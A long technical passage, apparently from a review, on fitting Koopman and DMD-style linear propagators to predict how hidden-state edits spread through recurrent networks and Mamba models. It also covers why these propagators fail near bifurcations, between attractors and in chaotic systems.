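The bilinear model has 77,356 regressors, more than Naiman and Azencot's 63,936 pairs. Keeping only 20 principal components of the state and 20 of the word vectors reduces the number to 440, but this may drop a direction that matters for an edit.

Input-dependent matrices also make it harder to reuse calculations, because each sequence of later inputs requires its own row vector for an output score. If we compute M for each word in advance, a row vector for 100 steps takes 6.6 million multiplications, as many as rerunning a plain 256-unit network once. Computing the row vector therefore saves time only if many edits are followed by the same inputs. Unlike a row vector from backpropagation, it works for any starting state.

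### When some units are unrecorded

An unrecorded unit acts like an unrecorded input. Suppose a researcher records the unit o and the input u, but not the unit v:

o′ = 0.5o + v
v′ = 0.9v + u

If u is independent random noise, v plays the same role for o as the correlated input did in the first example. DMDc again gives an eigenvalue of 0.966 for o. It also gives the input a weight of zero, because u reaches o only through v, one step too late for the regression to detect.

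Adding delayed copies of o and u fixes the forecast, since

oₜ₊₁ = 1.4oₜ − 0.45oₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁

This equation has the correct eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5, but Huang and colleagues show that its coefficients on past inputs depend on the hidden units' dynamics as well as on how the input enters. The fitted B therefore no longer isolates the effect of the input, and two networks with the same input weights but different hidden dynamics can have different fitted B matrices.

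Their alternative, subspace DMDc, estimates a state from the recordings before fitting the matrices:

1. At each time, collect a window of past observations and inputs and a window of future ones. The observations can be lifted first.
2. Remove whatever the future inputs explain from both the future observations and the past data.
3. Use the remaining past data to predict the remaining future observations. The past can influence these only through the state, and unpredictable noise drops out.
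4. Apply a singular value decomposition to the predictions and keep the leading directions. This gives an estimated state at each time.
5. Fit K and B by regressing each estimated state on the previous estimated state and input.

The method requires inputs that are persistently exciting and aren't a linear function of the state. It also requires recordings in which the state varies along all relevant directions. The coordinates of the estimated state may be mixtures of the network's own coordinates, as with the latent states of Tolle and colleagues.

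### Comparing networks with InputDSA

Huang and colleagues developed subspace DMDc to compare networks. Their method, InputDSA, extends dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced in 2023. DSA fits a DMD matrix to delayed recordings from each system and measures how different the two matrices are after the best rotation or reflection:

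min over Q of ‖K₁ − QK₂Qᵀ‖

Here Q is an orthogonal matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks on the three-bit memory task. The networks fell into groups by architecture when compared by the shapes of their trajectories, but their dynamics were nearly identical according to DSA.

DSA ignores inputs, so it can report a difference between two copies of the same network if they receive different inputs. The unit at the start of this section would get an eigenvalue of 0.966 with correlated inputs and 0.5 with independent ones. InputDSA instead aligns the matrices

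(B, KB, K²B, …)

from the two systems. The block KᵏB contains the predicted effects of a unit change in each input, k + 1 steps later. After finding the best alignment, InputDSA computes one distance between the K matrices and another between the B matrices.

To test it, Huang and colleagues simulated networks with 20 dimensions and observed only two of them for 5,000 steps. Two choices of recurrent matrix and two of input matrix gave four systems, and each ran with four different input sequences. Ideally, runs with the same recurrent matrix would form one cluster by state distance, and runs with the same input matrix would form one cluster by input distance. The silhouette score measures how well the clusters separate. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0 when distances within and between clusters are equal. In the example they report in detail, the scores were:

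| Method | Separation by state distance | Separation by input distance |
|---|---|---|
| DMD | 0.60 | – |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace DMDc also separated the systems best across 100 random repetitions. It continued to separate the input matrices well in networks of up to 1,000 dimensions, of which only two were observed, while DMDc never did so reliably.

These systems were fairly easy for a linear method because their recurrent nonlinearity was weak and the input never multiplied the state. DMD's score of 0.60 is higher than one might expect from a method that ignores inputs, probably because all the systems received the same kind of filtered noise. The resulting errors were similar and partly cancelled in the comparison.

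Huang and colleagues then applied InputDSA to 15 agents trained to find the source of a simulated odour plume. Each agent is a plain recurrent network that receives the local odour concentration and two components of the wind direction. They compared the five best agents, which found the source in 20–65% of 200 episodes, with five that never found it. The successful agents had similar input matrices (B), which were clearly different from those of the failed agents. The recurrent matrices didn't differ significantly between the groups. The singular values of B also fell off more slowly in the successful agents, so inputs influenced more directions of the hidden state.

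In recordings from four rats that turned towards the side with more clicks, InputDSA's measure of the inputs' influence on brain activity fell by a median of 48% once the rat seemed to have committed to a choice. DMDc didn't show a similar change, probably because the electrodes recorded only a small fraction of the neurons.

Subspace DMDc may be unnecessary or even harmful for an artificial network whose full hidden state is available. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) analysed 100 networks with fixed recurrent weights in control tasks. It used DMDc because the subspace fit was numerically unstable and produced distances above a million.

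These experiments compare fitted models with one another and don't test predicted edits. Such comparisons can still be useful despite errors that would ruin a prediction. When Huang and colleagues replaced the true inputs with random numbers in a network trained to control reaching movements, the state distances between training stages still correlated strongly with those from the true inputs. If every fitted K has a similar error, the distances between them can stay about right while each K predicts the wrong effect. Huang and colleagues suggest applying known perturbations to a model and a brain circuit and comparing the responses, which would be a more direct test.

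InputDSA assumes additive inputs, so it may not capture inputs that multiply the state. Separating the state's contribution from the input's can also be impossible when the state and input are synchronised or when the input is a linear function of the state.

### When outputs become inputs

When a network generates text, each word it produces becomes its next input, so an edit to its hidden state can change its later inputs, as in the maze agent. An intervention therefore has two effects to predict. One is the effect at fixed inputs, where the edited run receives the unedited run's inputs. The other is the effect in a live run, where the edited network's outputs determine its inputs.

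In an example from Proctor and colleagues, a state follows x′ = 1.5x + u, and a controller sets u = −x, so the recorded values halve at every step: 4, 2, 1, 0.5. DMD gives an eigenvalue of 0.5. DMDc recovers 1.5 if the input matrix B is known, but otherwise it can't separate the effect of the state from that of the input. If the inputs stay fixed, adding 1 to the state raises it by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, five steps later, as DMDc predicts when B is known. If the controller responds to the change, the effect is 0.5⁵, or 0.03, as DMD predicts.

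If the feedback is linear, with u = Vh, the effect in a live run is (K + BV)ᵏδ instead of Kᵏδ. *Generalization Analysis* uses this to make an LSTM more robust, adding a feedback term to the input and choosing V to limit how far disturbances can move the hidden state.

Text generation isn't linear, because a small change in the hidden state either changes the next word or doesn't. As a simple model, take h′ = 0.5h + u, where u is 1 if h is positive and −1 otherwise. Start at h = 0.1 and subtract 0.2:

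| Steps after the edit | Effect at fixed inputs | Effect in a live run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −3.05 |
| 3 | −0.025 | −3.525 |
| Many | 0 | −4 |

If the edit were −0.05, h would stay positive and the two effects would be the same. For text, the two effects are identical until the first word that differs between the runs, so a test on live runs should also score how well the model predicts when that word appears. An agent with continuous actions has no such initial period of agreement, since even a tiny change in its action can alter the next observation.

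One can predict a live run by forecasting the edited hidden state one step ahead, applying the network's output layer to find the next input, and repeating. The forecast can go badly wrong when two words have nearly equal scores, because a small error can then change which word is chosen and so change the input at every later step.

Feedback also makes fitted matrices harder to interpret. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* fits DMDc to agents in simple simulated environments, such as a cart balancing a pole, with the agents' actions as inputs. The eigenvalues of K changed as the agents learned. The physics of the cart is the same for every agent, so K would not change during training if the system were linear and the fit completely separated the effects of the actions from the cart's own dynamics. The changes may come from the agents visiting different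 parts of a nonlinear environment, or from the fit attributing some of the agent's behaviour to the cart.

With an artificial network, one can break the feedback loop during data collection by feeding it recorded or random inputs instead of its own outputs. This helps identify K and B, but random inputs may drive the network into states it rarely visits in normal use. Mixing some of these runs with ordinary ones is a reasonable compromise.

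## What changes for state-space models such as Mamba?

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose layers update their states linearly and leave the nonlinear computation to the parts in between. A linear state-space layer starts from a continuous-time rule, in which the state h changes at the rate Ah + Bx and the layer outputs y = Ch. Tiwari, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Mamba Operator*, give the usual conversion to discrete steps. If the input stays constant during a step of length Δ, the next state is

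h′ = e^(ΔA)h + B̄x, where B̄ = A⁻¹(e^(ΔA) − I)B ≈ ΔB for small Δ

These matrices are the same at every step. Adding δ to the state therefore changes the layer's output k steps later by Ce^(kΔA)δ, whatever the inputs are. A Koopman fit would add nothing here, because the weights already contain the exact linear propagator and its eigenvalues.

The drawback is that such a layer forgets at the same rate whatever it reads. Mamba, a language-model architecture from 2023, uses selective layers instead, in which the input sets the matrices:

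h′ = A(x)h + B(x)x

Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Bilinear Input Modulation for Mamba*, write out the update for a single number in the state:

h′ = e^(aΔ)h + Δbx

Here a is a fixed negative number, and the layer computes Δ and b from its current input. The retention factor e^(aΔ) is the fraction of the old value that remains after the step. A large Δ replaces the old value with a new one, while a Δ near zero leaves the old value nearly unchanged.

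Mamba computes Δ as ln(1 + e^s), where s is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If a = −1, the retention factor is 1/(1 + e^s), which is a sigmoid, like the forget gate of an LSTM. Unlike that gate, which also depends on the hidden state, Mamba's retention factor depends only on the layer's input.

### Edits within one layer

Because the update is linear in h, the effect of an edit after k steps is

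A(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁) ⋯ A(xₜ₊₁) A(xₜ) δ

This is exact for an edit of any size, unlike a product of Jacobians in an ordinary recurrent network. The network's forward pass provides all the matrices, so no fitting is needed.

The formula assumes the edit doesn't change the layer's inputs. This is true for a fixed text, because the inputs come from the words and the layers below, which don't depend on this layer's state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses the same fact to compute exact derivatives in three generations of Mamba. Mamba-2 shares one retention factor among a group of numbers, and Mamba-3 combines the decay with a rotation, but both remain linear in the state.

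In the original Mamba, A(x) is diagonal, so each number in the state evolves separately and the product simplifies to

δ · exp(a(Δₜ + Δₜ₊₁ + ⋯ + Δₜ₊ₖ₋₁))

We can therefore predict what remains of any edit with one subtraction and one exponential if we store the running total of the step sizes. The memory horizon now depends on the text. With a = −1, an edit decays to 1% of its size once the step sizes after it add up to 4.6, which may take anywhere from three to three thousand words.

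Suppose the retention factor alternates between 1.0 and 0.2. A factor of 1.0 means that Δ is zero, so the layer also writes nothing at that step and the state stays the same. The recorded states are therefore equally large before both kinds of step. If the new content is unrelated to the old, least squares gives the plain average of the two factors, 0.6. For an edit just before a step with factor 1.0, the predictions are:

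| Steps after the edit | True fraction left | Fitted constant of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.00032 | 0.0060 |

After ten steps, the prediction from the constant is 19 times too large. If the two factors came in random order, 0.0060 would be the correct average over many texts, but only because a few texts would contain very few 0.2 steps. In a typical text, about 0.00032 would remain.

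### Where nonlinearity returns

The edited layer's output goes into the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Later layers compute their step sizes from this vector, so the edit changes how much of their previous state they keep.

For example, suppose a later layer stores the value 10, with a = −1 and s = 0, so it keeps half of that value at the next step. If an edit to an earlier layer raises s by 1, the later layer keeps 2.69 instead of 5, an effect of −2.31. Raising s by 2 has an effect of −3.81, which is less than twice as large. If the later layer had stored 0, neither edit would change what it keeps. Because the edit's effect is multiplied by the value the later layer already stores, a linear propagator for both layers needs observables that combine their states.

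When the model generates text, each word it produces becomes an input, as in other recurrent networks. From the first changed word onwards, even the edited layer's matrices differ from those in the unedited run.

The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has 64 layers, each with 5,120 channels of 16 numbers, or 5.2 million numbers in total. A dense propagator K for the whole stack would need 27 trillion entries for these numbers alone, before adding any products between layers. The state also includes the last few inputs to each layer, which a short convolution combines before the recurrent update. Some newer models mix Mamba layers with attention layers, which store information about every earlier word, so their state grows with the text and no K of fixed size can cover all of it.

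It would be more practical to use the exact product for the edited layer and fit only that layer's influence on a chosen output. Even this influence depends strongly on context. Wang and Reid computed Jacobians from Mamba-2's residual stream to the final layer's output at the same word, for 200 passages of text. They measured the cosine similarity between Jacobians from different passages, which is 1 for matrices that are positive multiples of each other and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway through and 0.54 near the end. If the Jacobians are similar in size, the best single matrix at each of these layers would capture only about 3%, 16% and 54% of the sum of their squared entries. A fitted model would therefore need a lift that represents the context. These Jacobians are only indirect evidence about recurrent states, because they concern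 the residual stream.

Reducing the number of dimensions is also risky. Across three Mamba models, Wang and Reid found 16 output directions that captured 12–73% of the squared size of such derivatives, compared with less than 1% for random directions. But when they used these 16 directions alone to identify the concepts a model was using, their score fell by a median of 66%.

### Koopman models with Mamba-style matrices

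Control engineers have combined Koopman lifts with Mamba's changing matrices to model physical systems. Li, Han and Yin (2025), in *MamKO*, lift the measured state x to z = ψ(x) with a neural network and predict

zₖ₊₁ = Aₖzₖ + Bₖuₖ, x̂ₖ = Cₖzₖ

where u is the control input. A second neural network generates the matrices for the next 30 steps from recent states and inputs. The model also allows modes that grow, which Mamba's negative a rules out.

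Unlike in Mamba, Aₖ doesn't depend on the current input. This keeps the prediction linear in the planned inputs, so a controller can find the best plan by convex optimisation without getting stuck in local minima. This design would be poor for predicting the effects of edits to a language model, because how much of an edit survives depends on later words.

MamKO forecast all five test systems more accurately than a Koopman model with a fixed K. An ordinary neural network was more accurate than MamKO on two of them, a gene network and a chemical reactor. In control tests, MamKO's control cost was 4% to 92% lower than the fixed-K model's. On the cart balancing a pole, MamKO took 0.010 seconds to make each control decision, while the neural network took 0.74 seconds.

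Pagi and Sorek (2026), in *Bilinear Mamba-Koopman Neural MPC for Varying Dynamics*, make the transition depend on the current input again:

zₖ₊₁ = (diag(A) + Σᵢ uₖ,ᵢGᵢ)zₖ + Bₖuₖ

This is the bilinear form from the previous section, except that Bₖ changes over time. The version they implement takes exponentials of the two parts of the transition separately. The matrices Gᵢ start at zero, so training begins from MamKO itself. The mean squared errors over 30-step forecasts were:

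| System | MamKO, as published | MamKO, retrained by Pagi and Sorek | Bilinear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.00065 | 0.00063 | about 0.00045 |
| The same with changing friction | 0.00043 | 0.0078 | 0.0074 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.0029 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| The same with a decaying catalyst | 0.0097 | 0.00071 | 0.00088 |

On the two changing systems, the published and retrained versions of MamKO differ by factors of 18 and 14, far more than the retrained version differs from the bilinear model. Pagi and Sorek could not close the gap for the cart with changing friction. The clearest improvement in forecasting is therefore on the ordinary cart and pole. The bilinear model also reduced the control cost by 30% on the reactor with a decaying catalyst, but each control step took about ten times as long.

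Fujii and Yamakita instead add products of state and input to Mamba itself. Their first version lets the previous state alter the input before the layer computes Δ, so the update is no longer linear in h and the exact product no longer applies. Their second version adds an input-dependent matrix to A(x), which keeps the update linear. On a standard test that requires multiplying remembered inputs, the error was 0.0012 for the first version, 0.0013 for the second and 0.0042 for ordinary Mamba. The linear version therefore gets almost all of the benefit while keeping exact propagation. On a pendulum task, though, training the linear version failed for one of 11 random seeds.

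These hybrids model physical systems and don't explain what a trained language model does. *Echo* (Sridhar and Johansen, 2026) does use a Koopman operator in a language model, alongside Mamba-2 layers. As the model processes its input, it fits a matrix that predicts each "key", a vector used to look up stored information, from the previous one. This is essentially DMD with a ridge penalty. At 50 million parameters, models with this component recalled every stored item in a synthetic test, while a pure Mamba-2 model scored about 3%. But the matrix describes keys, not Mamba's recurrent states, and is meant to improve recall.

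### Edits to trained Mamba models

Researchers have edited the activity of trained Mamba models since at least 2024, and a propagator would need to predict the effects of such edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another, to find where the model recalls facts. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) adds steering vectors to the residual stream of a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters. For many behaviours, steering had a somewhat weaker effect than in a transformer of similar size.

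Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied selected activity inside state-space layers by a constant. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. A factor of 5 worked best, followed by 2. The other values they tried, between 0.1 and 100, reduced performance.

Wang and Reid edit the recurrent states directly. They average, over 1,000 passages, the derivatives of the final layer's activity with respect to the state, which gives one linear map from state to output. This map resembles a linear propagator without a lift, except that it sums the effects at all later words. They use it to get a direction in the state for each word in the vocabulary.

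In one test, the model has to name a country and would normally answer "Canada". The edit moves the state from the "Canada" direction towards the "Brazil" direction, and it succeeds if "Brazil" becomes one of the five likeliest next words. A harder test replaces an intermediate idea. If the question asks for Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the model should answer "Isaac". With edits to the recurrent state alone, the results were:

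| Model | Target word in top five | Random edits of the same size | Correct answer in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 0 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 0 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 3 to 10 | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (Mamba-2 with attention) | 489 of 621 | 3 to 17 | 5 of 90 |

Even without an edit, the three Mamba models gave the requested answer in one of the 90 harder trials, so only Mamba-3 among them shows a clear effect.

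On Mamba-2, reversing the edit made the target word less likely relative to other words in all 335 trials. Much smaller edits improved the word's rank in 332 of them. An averaged linear map can therefore predict the direction of an effect well, even though the underlying derivatives vary with context.

The size and form of the edit also matter. When Wang and Reid instead swapped the state's coordinates along the two word directions, the swap succeeded in only 1 of 335 trials on Mamba-2. They also removed up to ten of the word directions most active in the model's state, and all 37 correct answers stayed correct. A good propagator would have to predict these failures too.

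Two edits that each raise a word's rank can lower it when combined. In one Mamba-1 trial, "Brazil" started as the 20th most likely word. It rose to first after an edit to the residual stream and to second after an edit to the recurrent state, but fell to 11,560th after both. Each edit's size depends on the activity at that point, which the other edits have already changed, so this trial doesn't prove that the effects of fixed edits are non-additive.

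Wang and Reid edited many layers at every word of the prompt and scored the next word, so their experiments can't directly test a propagator's predictions of how the effect of a single edit changes over 1, 10 or 100 steps. The paired runs described earlier, with an edit at a single word, would measure that change.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted DMD or EDMD to the recurrent states of a Mamba language model. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) applies DMD to transformers, treating layers as time steps. *DMDIntel* (2026) fits DMD, with and without delayed copies, to the hidden states of large language models to estimate how much each input word contributes to each mode.

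A single Mamba layer would be a convenient place to start, because the exact product of its transition matrices gives the true effect of every edit at every horizon. One could fit K to the layer's recorded states and measure the error caused by averaging over inputs, without rerunning the model for each edit.

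## Why does it fail near bifurcations and between attractors?

A network with one unit is enough to show both failures. Take the rule

h′ = tanh(wh)

with a positive weight w and no input. Zero is a fixed point for every w, and the slope of the rule there is w. If w is below 1, activity decays to zero, and once h is small each step multiplies it by about w. If w is above 1, zero is unstable and the network settles at one of two attractors, which are at 0.859 and −0.859 for w = 1.5. Mathematicians call the change at w = 1 a pitchfork bifurcation, because one branch of fixed points splits into three.

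### Decay without a time scale

For w below 1 and small h, the decay is a sum of modes with eigenvalues w, w³, w⁵ and so on. At w = 0.5 these are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.031, so the first mode soon accounts for almost all of the decay. At w = 0.99 they are 0.99, 0.970 and 0.951, so several modes matter for dozens of steps.

At w = 1 the decay is no longer exponential. For small h, tanh(h) is about h − h³/3, so 1/h² grows by about 2/3 at each step. After many steps this gives

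h ≈ √(3/(2t))

from any positive starting state. *Universal finite-time scaling* (2024) derives the same 1/√t decay for pitchfork bifurcations in general. At a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and vanish, the decay goes as 1/t.

No linear propagator can match this at long times, because its forecast is a finite sum of terms λᵏ, multiplied by powers of k if eigenvalues coincide. Such a sum either shrinks exponentially or doesn't shrink to zero.

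Suppose we add 0.5 to h = 0. The unedited run stays at zero, so the edited state equals the intervention effect, and it takes about 60,000 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size. The Jacobian at zero is 1, which predicts that the effect never fades. A DMD fit to states near 0.5 gives an eigenvalue of 0.924, which predicts a fall to 1% in 58 steps. Adding h³ to the dictionary and taking the coefficients from the Taylor series gives a forecast of 0.5 − 0.042k after k steps. At 100 steps the forecast is −3.7, but the true value is 0.12. The observable 1/h² would give an almost perfect forecast because it grows by a nearly constant amount each step, but it is infinite at the attractor.

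*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) uses the growing error of a finite Koopman model as a warning that a system is close to a bifurcation. Near the stability boundary, slow modes accumulate and random fluctuations grow, and both increase the error. If a network's closure error rises as someone varies a weight or a constant input, a nearby bifurcation is one possible cause.

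### An edit that crosses a boundary

Now set w = 1.5 and start at the positive attractor. Subtracting 0.8 leaves h at 0.059, which is still positive, so the network returns to where it was. Subtracting 1.0 leaves h at −0.141, and the network moves to the other attractor. The slope of the rule at either attractor is 0.394, so the Jacobian predicts that both effects die out:

| Steps after the edit | True effect of −0.8 | True effect of −1.0 | Jacobian's prediction for −1.0 |
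|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.77 | −1.07 | −0.39 |
| 3 | −0.66 | −1.28 | −0.06 |
| 5 | −0.46 | −1.55 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.02 | −1.71 | 0.00 |
| Many | 0 | −1.72 | 0 |

Multiplying the exact Jacobians along the unedited run gives the same wrong answer, because that run never leaves the attractor. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves that in plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, the product of Jacobians shrinks exponentially to zero along any run that converges to a stable fixed point or cycle. The product therefore can't predict a permanent effect, whatever the size of the edit.

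EDMD fails differently. With h and h³ as observables and recorded states spread evenly from −1 to 1, least squares gives

```
K = | 1.40  -0.53 |
    | 0.40   0.44 |
```

After ten steps, this matrix predicts an effect of about −1.1 for the smaller edit, where the true effect is −0.02, and about −1.9 for the larger one, where the true effect is −1.71. The true long-run effect jumps from 0 to −1.72 as the edit passes −0.859, but the fitted model predicts a gradual change. The model's largest eigenvalue is 1.065, so its forecasts also grow without limit.

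### Why no continuous lift separates the attractors

A larger dictionary can sharpen the slope, but no finite set of continuous observables can both make K exact and distinguish the two attractors. To see why, suppose a continuous lift ψ satisfies ψ(tanh(1.5h)) = Kψ(h) for every h, and let a = 0.859.

1. If h is positive, the network converges to a. Since ψ is continuous, Kᵏψ(h) converges to ψ(a). If h is negative, Kᵏψ(h) converges to ψ(−a). If h is zero, it stays at ψ(0).
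2. So Kᵏv converges for every lifted state v, and therefore for every linear combination of lifted states. Call the limit Lv. L is a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, so it is continuous.
3. Let h shrink to zero from above. Then ψ(h) approaches ψ(0), so Lψ(h) approaches Lψ(0), which is ψ(0). But Lψ(h) equals ψ(a) the whole way, so ψ(a) = ψ(0).
4. Letting h rise to zero from below gives ψ(−a) = ψ(0) in the same way.

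The lift therefore maps both attractors to the same vector, and no decoder can distinguish them. If h is one of the observables, ψ(a) and ψ(−a) differ, so an exact K can't exist.

The argument extends to larger networks with a constant input, provided that every trajectory settles at one of finitely many fixed points. Lψ(h) then changes continuously with h but can take only finitely many values, so it can't change at all along a path from one basin of attraction to another. (An attractor's basin is the set of states that converge to it.)

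An approximate lift can still separate the attractors for a limited time. For example, the observable tanh(50h) hardly changes from step to step unless h is within about 0.05 of zero. *Koopman Operator for Stability Analysis* (2025) reports a favourable case, a system with an unstable fixed point and an attracting cycle around it. A kernel-based fit over the whole region predicted trajectories very well, but it had eigenvalues larger than 1 in absolute value, and any forecast that includes a mode with such an eigenvalue eventually diverges.

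### The general theorem and its exceptions

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove a more general result for systems that evolve in continuous time. A limit set consists of the states that a trajectory keeps coming back to, arbitrarily closely and arbitrarily late. It may be a fixed point, a cycle or a chaotic attractor, and unstable fixed points count too. Their theorem requires that:

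- any two states in the region are connected by a path within it;
- every trajectory stays bounded and doesn't approach a point missing from the region;
- there are more than one but at most countably many limit sets.

Under these conditions, every continuous lift to a finite linear system maps all the limit sets to the same set.

The proof depends on a difference between the basins of linear and nonlinear systems. In a linear system, the states that share a limit set form a closed set, one that includes its boundary. The lifted region would therefore split into countably many separate closed pieces, one for each distinct lifted limit set. By a theorem of Sierpiński, a path-connected set can't split in this way, so there is only one piece. In the tanh network, by contrast, zero is on the boundary of the positive basin but not in it.

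The theorem covers the Duffing oscillator, which has two stable fixed points and an unstable one between them. It also covers the Van der Pol oscillator, whose only attractor is a cycle, because the unstable fixed point inside the cycle is a second limit set. A single attractor therefore does not guarantee an exact lift.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to lifts learned from data. If the samples eventually fill the region, any continuous lift that distinguishes two limit sets will fail to fit the data perfectly once there are enough samples, spaced closely enough in time. This applies to both polynomials and neural-network encoders. They don't establish how large the error must be and leave that to future work.

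Each condition matters. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has attractors at 1 and −1 and an unstable point at zero. Removing zero leaves two disconnected regions, and the observable 1/x² − 1 decays exactly exponentially in both. An edit that moves the state from one region to the other has to jump across zero, and the observable becomes arbitrarily large near zero.

The systems that Arathoon and Kvalheim constructed, with several isolated fixed points and an exact lift, have unbounded trajectories. Their simplest example starts from a three-dimensional linear system whose states move along hyperbolas in horizontal planes. Each plane has one fixed point, so the fixed points form a vertical line. They take the planes at heights z = 0 and z = 1, cut a quadrant out of each, and join the cut edges with a smooth surface made of whole trajectories. The resulting sheet is a bent version of an ordinary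 plane and meets the line of fixed points only twice. The height z is an observable that stays constant along every trajectory and has a different value at each fixed point.

This works because both fixed points are unstable and trajectories near the join run off to infinity. Arathoon and Kvalheim point out that such a lift would be impossible if there were several stable fixed points, or if trajectories led from one fixed point to another. The units of a tanh network always stay between −1 and 1, so these counterexamples don't solve the problem for these networks.

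### Memory networks

A network that remembers discrete items usually stores them as separate attractors. Smith and colleagues trained a 100-unit GRU together with its linear approximation on the three-bit task. The GRU has eight fixed points, one for each combination of bits. Its input is constant between pulses, and if every state then settles at a fixed point, an exact continuous lift would send all eight fixed points to the same vector and lose all three bits. An edit that flips a bit changes the output until the next pulse on that channel, and a linear propagator can't represent this kind of effect exactly.

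A single K is more promising for a network that remembers a continuous quantity, such as a running total, than for one that stores bits. The theorem allows uncountably many limit sets, and a linear system with an eigenvalue of 1 has a line of fixed points. The sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues have a curve of approximate fixed points, which is close to this.

### Changing the weight or the input

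An operator fitted on one side of a bifurcation can be qualitatively wrong on the other. Suppose K is fitted to the one-unit network at w = 0.9, and the weight then rises to 1.1. If we add 0.01 to h = 0, the old K predicts that the effect fades by 10% per step. In the new network, the effect grows until h reaches 0.503, about 50 times the size of the edit.

Making K depend on w solves only part of this problem. Extrapolating the eigenvalue from 0.9 to 1.1 predicts the initial growth correctly, but the forecast then grows forever instead of levelling off at 0.503. The impossibility argument also applies at each weight above 1. A parameter-dependent K is therefore reasonable between settings with the same attractors, but not across a bifurcation.

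A constant input can also cause a bifurcation. With h′ = tanh(1.5h + u), the negative attractor disappears when u exceeds 0.208. At u = 0.3 the only attractor is at 0.936, and subtracting 1.0 from the state there has no lasting effect. At u = 0.21, a state that starts at −0.859 lingers near −0.58 for about 80 steps before it moves to the positive side, so someone with a short recording could easily conclude that the negative attractor still exists. DMDc can't capture the disappearance, because its additive input term can't remove an attractor. Padding in text is also a constant input, and the attractors during padding may not exist while the network processes words.

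Inputs that change quickly can cause failures even without a bifurcation. *Koopman early warning signals* describes rate-induced tipping, in which an attractor moves faster than the system can follow and the state ends up elsewhere. The proposed Koopman model for this case includes variables for the recent history of the external conditions.

### Tests between steady states of a fluid

Page and Kerswell (2018), in *Koopman mode expansions between simple invariant solutions*, studied what DMD finds along a trajectory from an unstable state to an attractor. An edit that lands near a basin boundary starts a run of this kind. They began with the equation dR/dt = R − R³, which behaves like the tanh network just above w = 1 after rescaling. Near the attractor at R = 1,

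R = 1 − y/2 + 3y²/8 − …, where y = (1 − R²)/R²

The quantity y decays exactly exponentially, so each term is a Koopman mode. The series converges only if y is below 1, which requires R to be above 0.707. At R = 0.5, the first four terms are 1, −1.5, 3.4 and −8.4, so adding modes makes the forecast worse. Another series, made of growing modes, converges only when R is below 0.707, which Page and Kerswell call the crossover point.

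They then applied DMD with the observables R, R², R³ and R⁴ to a trajectory that starts at 0.001 and reaches the crossover point at about time 7. A window from time 0 to 5 gave the growth rates of the unstable state, and a window from 10 to 20 gave the decay rates of the attractor, but a window from 5 to 15 gave neither set of rates.

The same thing happened in a simulation of plane Couette flow, the flow of a fluid between two plates moving in opposite directions. At a Reynolds number of 135 (a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity), the flow has two stable steady states and an unstable one on the boundary between their basins. Page and Kerswell moved a window of 100 time units along a trajectory from the unstable state to one of the stable ones. Early windows gave a growth rate of 0.020 and integer multiples of it. Late windows gave an oscillation decaying at a rate of −0.017,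 and its combinations. For windows that ended between about 700 and 800, the eigenvalues changed from one window to the next. Forecasts fitted on either side were accurate until about time 750 and blew up beyond it.

At a Reynolds number of 150, the formerly stable state is unstable and the flow settles into a cycle. Windows of 50 time units gave a frequency close to that of the unstable state but the wrong growth rate. Windows of 200 units captured the approach to the cycle but missed the unstable state, because the flow didn't stay near it long enough. Pooling whole trajectories from a network with several attractors may therefore give eigenvalues that belong to none of them.

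### Chaos

In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that the product of Jacobians then grows without limit for almost every trajectory that approaches the chaotic attractor, so the effect predicted from this product eventually exceeds the size of the attractor. In the map x′ = 2x² − 1, on which Korda and Mezić tested EDMD, small differences double per step on average, so an edit of one millionth becomes as large as the state after about 20 steps.

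A finite K can't predict the effect beyond that point, since its modes can only grow, decay or oscillate regularly. Chaotic systems often have a continuous spectrum, a continuous range of frequencies instead of separate eigenvalues. *fSRD* (2026) notes that no finite set of eigenfunctions defined over the whole state space can capture such dynamics. Short forecasts may still be accurate, and averages over many runs may be predictable even when a single edited run is not.

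### One operator per basin

When a system has several attractors, the most direct remedy is to fit a separate linear model in each basin. *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) trains an encoder for systems in which the appropriate linear law depends on the basin. *fSRD* also uses several local operators, and the Jacobian switching system similarly chooses among expansion points.

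In the tanh network, fitting near the two attractors gives

h′ ≈ 0.394h + 0.520 sign(h)

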